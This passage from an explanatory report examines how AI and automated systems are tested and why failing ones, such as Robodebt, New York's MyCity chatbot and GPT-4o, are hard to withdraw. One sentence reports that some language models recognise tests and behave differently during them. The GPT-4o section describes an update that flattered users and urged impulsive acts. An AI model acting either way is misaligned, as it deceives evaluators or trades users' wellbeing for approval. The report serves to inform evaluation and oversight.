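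None of these newer studies repeats the Oxford trial with current models and members of the public. The trial is good evidence that testing a model alone can give the wrong answer, but it used older models, so it is weak evidence about how well people do with today's chatbots.

A failed test can mislead for similar reasons. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health that found it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers compared the original exam-style format with messages written the way patients write, and found that the format affected how often the models seemed to fail. A regulator that used only the exam format might have rejected a product for a fault that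 patients would rarely encounter.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Companies can also design a product to pass a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

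The emissions test had a clear measure, a numerical threshold and a legal penalty, but it was weak because Volkswagen knew exactly what it would involve. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment on board. The EU has since added road tests to its approval rules.

With AI, this can happen without a dishonest engineer. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that some language models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

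### Better tests

Evaluators can keep their test questions secret, which prevents leaks and makes it harder to prepare for the exact test. They can publish the scoring rules and some sample questions to be fair to small companies. They also need to limit how often a supplier may try. Suppose a supplier submits 100 versions that each get 80% of questions right on average, and the test has 500 questions. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best score will probably be between 84% and 85% by luck alone. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

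Independent testers have less reason to choose an easy test. They should obtain the product the way a customer would, as the West Virginia researchers did, because a supplier could prepare a special version for them. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to publish the result for every test case as well as the average, so that others can look for patterns. They mention an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital could learn from those misses to use the system alongside its radiologists instead of replacing them.

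For a product that people use directly, the best evidence comes from a trial with those people. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) compares such trials to the ones drug companies must run. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar recommend testing a product on its actual tasks with a wide range of users, before and after release. They run organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from this advice, but the Oxford trial supports it.

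Trials with people are slow and expensive. *MedRoundsQA* proposes testing with simulated patients first and saving human trials for later. That is a sensible way to reject bad products cheaply, but simulated patients may answer questions more helpfully than real ones, so a product shouldn't pass just because it does well with them.

Staged release limits how many people a bad system can harm while the evidence builds up. If the hospital starts with 300 patients and sees no serious harm from the tool, the true rate of serious harm is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. After 3,000 patients without serious harm, it is probably below 0.1%. The hospital could write down the number of patients for each stage and the number of harmful errors that would return the tool to the previous stage. It would need to look for those errors actively, since staff rarely notice missed cases.

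## Why are failing AI systems hard to withdraw?

An organization that sets a rule for switching off a failing system might not follow it. Governments and companies have withdrawn many automated systems, but often long after outsiders had shown that the systems were failing.

### What ended the systems that governments dropped

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, a study by the Data Justice Lab, looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, official documents and websites. They found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. Many had more than one cause:

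| Factor in the decision | Cases (of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Nine of the 19 legal actions were city council bans, and ten were legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still pending, and in the other the agency dropped the system before a court reviewed it. Governments stopped 31 of the 61 systems only after putting them into use. The study can't show how many failing systems are still running, because it covered only systems that had stopped.

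Redden and colleagues had no separate category for cost, but a newer study suggests that it matters. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) examined 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents and surveyed people who work on AI. Money, staff or computing power contributed to only four of the 91 decisions, but to nine of the 17 cases from the survey. Although the survey had only 28 usable responses, it seems likely that lack of resources ends many projects before the public hears of them. Five of those 17 cases involved systems that respondents thought their organisations should have dropped but hadn't. Most respondents knew of no formal process for making such a decision.

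In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which succeeded in at least one place. Most owners who gave up a system did so by choice, and publicity could make them act quickly. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool for screening child abuse reports when the Associated Press published a critical story. The state decided to stop two weeks later. Withdrawal took much longer, often several years, when critics had to rely on courts or regulators.

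### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare benefits that people had received by under-reporting their income. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but few automated systems have a better-documented history. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, they had to explain the difference or repay money.

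Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then had no income and claimed benefits for the other six. The software would treat her as having earned A$500 every fortnight, including the 13 for which she had correctly reported no income.

The Department of Social Services had received advice in 2014 that this method might be unlawful. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015 based on a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while the two departments were preparing it.

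The Australian government set a target in advance. It forecast savings of A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. The target included no limit on incorrect debts, and a payment counted as a saving even if the person didn't owe the money.

By March 2017 the department had sent letters to more than 200,000 people, and about 20% of them turned out to owe nothing, according to SBS's *Department tells Senate inquiry Centrelink’s robo-debt scheme should stay* (2017). The true share was probably higher, because the department could treat a debt as real if the person failed to disprove it. Recipients, welfare groups, the staff union and opposition senators objected. The head of the department told senators that the system should continue and that the department was making refinements, such as simpler wording.

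The department had paused the scheme that January while the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. In June a Senate committee called for another halt, but the government refused, according to iTnews' *Govt rejects damning report on DHS' robodebt program*.

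In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law, and in November the government announced it would stop raising debts on averages alone. The scheme had affected more than 500,000 people by then. The Independent puts the total redress, including cancelled and refunded debts, at about A$2.4 billion, which is more than the scheme was originally supposed to save. A court approved the latest A$475 million of it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

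### New York's MyCity chatbot

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. It advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told business owners that they could take their workers' tips, according to VICE. The reporters collected wrong answers but did not measure an overall error rate. The city doesn't seem to have published an error rate or any standard that the chatbot had to meet.

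The chatbot was still online that April, when The Markup (2024) described a recording of a partner at Nuvalence, a company that worked on the chatbot. He said every conversation with the city's small-business commissioner had been about "How do we get to yes?" and that they would work through concerns without slowing things down. TechRadar reports that Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot and said improvements would make it the best of its kind.

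His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in late January 2026 that he would end the chatbot, nearly 22 months after the reporters exposed its errors. He called it "functionally unusable" and used it as an example of waste behind the city's $12 billion budget gap, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The chatbot cost about half a million dollars, or 0.004% of the gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap. The Markup (2026) reported that the city had no removal date at the time, but VICE has since described the chatbot as discontinued.

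### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained publicly, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty.

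Retiring GPT-4o was harder than undoing one update to it. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours because paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That could still be a few hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. OpenAI justified the retirement by low use and better new models, not by a failed test.

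### Failure is arguable without an agreed test

The head of Australia's Department of Human Services told senators that the letters to people who owed nothing were not errors, because the department was only asking for clarification, according to Crikey. On that view, the system had worked when someone replied and turned out to owe nothing. Adams could likewise promise a better chatbot indefinitely, because nobody had decided how good it had to be or by when.

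The Ombudsman suggested that the department settle the Australian argument by testing "a sizeable sample of debts", including those of people who had never replied (quoted in Crikey, 2017). With a random sample of 1,000 debts, the department could have measured an error rate of around 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. But the test was not a condition for restarting the scheme.

Automatic expiry is one remedy for endless argument, because a system then stops unless somebody makes the case for keeping it. Germany has tried this with provisionally listed health apps, and some have lost public funding as a result. Robodebt, by contrast, restarted after a pause without anyone having to show that its debts were accurate. Expiry can still fail if officials relabel the system to avoid the rule, as ICE may have done when it moved its number-plate tool back to "pilot".

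### Staff and processes come to depend on the tool

Organisations often buy an AI system to save money on the process it replaces. Once the old staff have left, the organisation can't simply switch the system off and return to what it did before. The US National Eating Disorders Association, for example, had just dismissed its helpline staff when users found that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association withdrew Tessa, but that did not bring back the helpline.

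A failing AI system is easier to withdraw if staff maintain a fallback, meaning another way of doing the job. In 2020 British exam boards used an algorithm to adjust the grades of students who couldn't sit exams during the pandemic. After protests they dropped the algorithm's results and used teachers' grades instead. They could do this within days because teachers had already submitted those grades, although they were much more generous than a normal year's results. Michigan also went back to human assessments of unemployment fraud after its MIDAS system failed, and in 2017 it required manual checks by law, according to Redden and colleagues.

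Maintaining a fallback uses up some of the money the AI system was meant to save. The hypothetical hospital would need nurses to stay practised at scoring patients by hand, perhaps by turning off the alert tool for one shift a month. That expense is easier to justify for a tool that monitors patients at risk of dying than for one that books meeting rooms. Airlines have a fallback at little extra cost, because they can usually fly other aircraft when a regulator grounds one model.

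### Contracts can have no way out

Indiana's contract for automating its welfare system tied the state to its supplier even though the system did not work as promised. Thousands of people lost food stamps, health cover or other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the supplier still expected the state to honour the contract, and that the two sued each other in a long and expensive dispute.

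An exit clause would let the buyer leave without a penalty if the system missed its criterion. The hospital's contract could say that payments stop if the tool catches fewer than 80% of deteriorating patients. It should also require the supplier to return the hospital's data in a usable format and help with the changeover. Without those terms, the hospital might have the right to leave but be unable to do so in practice. A supplier would probably charge more for this risk, but if it won't offer the clause at any reasonable price, it may lack confidence in the system.

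Exit clauses are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. None of the three studies of abandoned systems compares contracts with and without them.

### Officials would have to admit a mistake

The person who can switch off a system is often the one who bought it and has a reputation to protect. Adams defended the MyCity chatbot until he left office. Mamdani, who had not approved it, could gain politically by ending it. In Australia the department also had a financial reason to keep its system running. The Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations* pointed out that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income.

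A commitment made before the results are known can make stopping less embarrassing, as it may have done for the maker of Relyvrio. The stronger remedy is to give the decision to someone other than the buyer, and governments have tried several versions:

- The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an outside review of a predictive policing system during a four-year trial. The review informed its decision not to adopt the system.
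- In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general reviewed a programme called LASER, which used data to pick out people and places for police attention. The department suspended it in 2019.
- Australia's Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, received misleading information and found the scheme lawful.
- Idaho residents went to court over cuts to their home care and won, but their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts, according to Johnson and colleagues.

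An outside reviewer therefore needs access to the evidence as well as independence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations about dealing with the Ombudsman. That should help the next investigation, although the Ombudsman can still only recommend that a department stop using a system.

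### Users may want to keep it

OpenAI (2026) learned that some ChatGPT users relied on GPT-4o for creative work and preferred its conversational style. The Decoder describes that style as complacent and people-pleasing, so some users were attached to roughly the quality that had made the April update unsafe. A product's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is good for the people who enjoy it.

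Rolling back to an earlier version worked well in April 2025. OpenAI still had the previous version, and users had spent only three days with the new one. A hospital should likewise insist on having the last version that passed its tests ready to run. However, a rollback can't undo advice that people have already followed, and it doesn't help if the old version has the same fault.

Staged rollout also limits how many people become attached to a bad version, but its success depends on what the developer measures at each stage. OpenAI's small trial didn't catch the problem because users liked the flattering version. Robodebt also began as a pilot, and the government expanded it anyway. A trial of any size needs a result that would end it.

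### Switching off can also do harm

If the invented hospital had let its manual checks lapse, switching off the alert tool overnight could kill patients whom even a mediocre tool would have flagged. People who use a chatbot for emotional support may also be distressed if it disappears without warning. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT, and by then most users had moved to newer models.

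How quickly to withdraw a system depends on what it does wrong. Staff should immediately stop using a tool that is injuring people and do its work themselves, but they can take some weeks to phase out one that merely fails to help. The hospital's 30-day limit suits a tool that fails to help but is too slow for one that injures people. The hospital could add a rule letting a senior doctor suspend the tool immediately, and rehearse the suspension in advance.

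Withdrawing a system also leaves its past decisions in place. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners did not revisit them, so job applicants rejected by an abandoned tool stayed rejected. Idaho's settlement was an exception because it restored the original amounts of home-care budgets that the algorithm had cut. A withdrawal plan should specify who will review past decisions and pay for the errors.

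### Models inside other products

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through its API, which other companies use to build models into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A company may have tested its product with one version of a model and adjusted its instructions to suit that version's behavior. If that version is withdrawn, the company has to test everything again. Some products may stop working safely, and customers may not know which model a product uses.

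Developers usually deal with this by giving notice and running both versions for a time. OpenAI, for example, lets some organisations keep older models for a limited period while they adapt their work (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). This is reasonable for routine retirements but much less suitable for a model with a dangerous fault, because people keep using the faulty model throughout the transition. A company whose product affects people's safety should therefore have a second model already tested.

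An advantage of central control is that a supplier can cut off every customer at once. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police, agreed in 2020 to stop offering its service in Canada while privacy regulators were investigating. The regulators did not have to persuade each police force separately.

### Published weights cannot be called back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's help. The developer can delete the download page or change the licence for new users, but it can't delete or change existing copies and usually doesn't know who has them. People also modify the models they download, so a fault can persist in models with other names. By contrast, a software recall can fix a fleet of driverless taxis because the company still controls the cars.

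Even taking down a less complete release may achieve little. In 2023 Stanford University ended the public demonstration of its language model Alpaca. Chappidi and Singh note that critics had worried about misinformation, while the university's spokesperson cited the cost of running the demonstration. The code and training data stayed online, so other people could rebuild the model.

Websites that host models can remove a dangerous one, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. That would deter casual users more than determined ones. A better time to act is before publication. Developers can first offer a model only through their own servers, where they can still switch it off, and publish the weights later if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI tried a related approach with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing progressively larger versions over nine months. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before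 it released the largest, but GPT-2 was too weak to be much of a test.

The permanence of published weights also protects users. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using the version it tested, even if the developer retires it. But a regulator can't count on withdrawal to reduce the harm from a bad model, so it should set stricter criteria for publication.
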